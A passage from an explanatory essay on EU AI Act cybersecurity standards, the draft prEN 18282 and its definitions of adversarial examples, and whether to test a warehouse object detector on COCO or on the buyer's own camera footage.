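Technical standards are supposed to define "appropriate level" in terms a provider can test. The Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

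The most relevant draft standard here is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), which is meant to support Article 15's paragraph on attackers. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published the draft in May and took comments until 15 July. The draft has sections on testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria, which are the main parts of a threat model and a pass mark.

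The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which would exclude a bold patch on a coat. A tester who wants to include patches can use the draft's term "model evasion" instead, because its definition has no size limit.

The final version may come quickly because CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the last formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry goes well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next edition, so the first may keep faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

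A provider that follows a published standard won't immediately be presumed to comply with the matching part of the act either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission must first review the standard and then submit it for reference in the EU's Official Journal.

### COCO or the user's own camera?

Vassilev and colleagues call results in this field "routinely incomparable" because papers differ in their assumptions and methods, and they want standard benchmarks. COCO and VOC already provide shared tests that anyone can repeat, and a provider can't choose easy photographs for them. Buyers also know roughly what a good clean score is, so they would notice if a defence had lowered a detector's score by ten points. If every provider tested only on its own site, nobody could tell whether a high score came from a strong detector or an easy site.

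But the warehouse owner can't use COCO to answer their question. Its pictures are separate photographs from Flickr, while the owner's camera films from above the door and the alarm combines many frames. Most of COCO's 80 classes are irrelevant to the warehouse, and the attacker may be wearing an adversarial patch. Under the draft EU standard, the provider also starts from the individual system, working out its operating circumstances and the resulting threats before choosing tests. The danger is that providers can assume a weak attacker, and a buyer will notice only if the report describes that attacker in full.

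I would use COCO to compare detectors and the site test to decide whether to install one. A buyer with little money should spend it on the site test, because nobody else will have tested the detector over that warehouse door. Others may already have attacked the same public weights on the same COCO images, and their results are free to look up.
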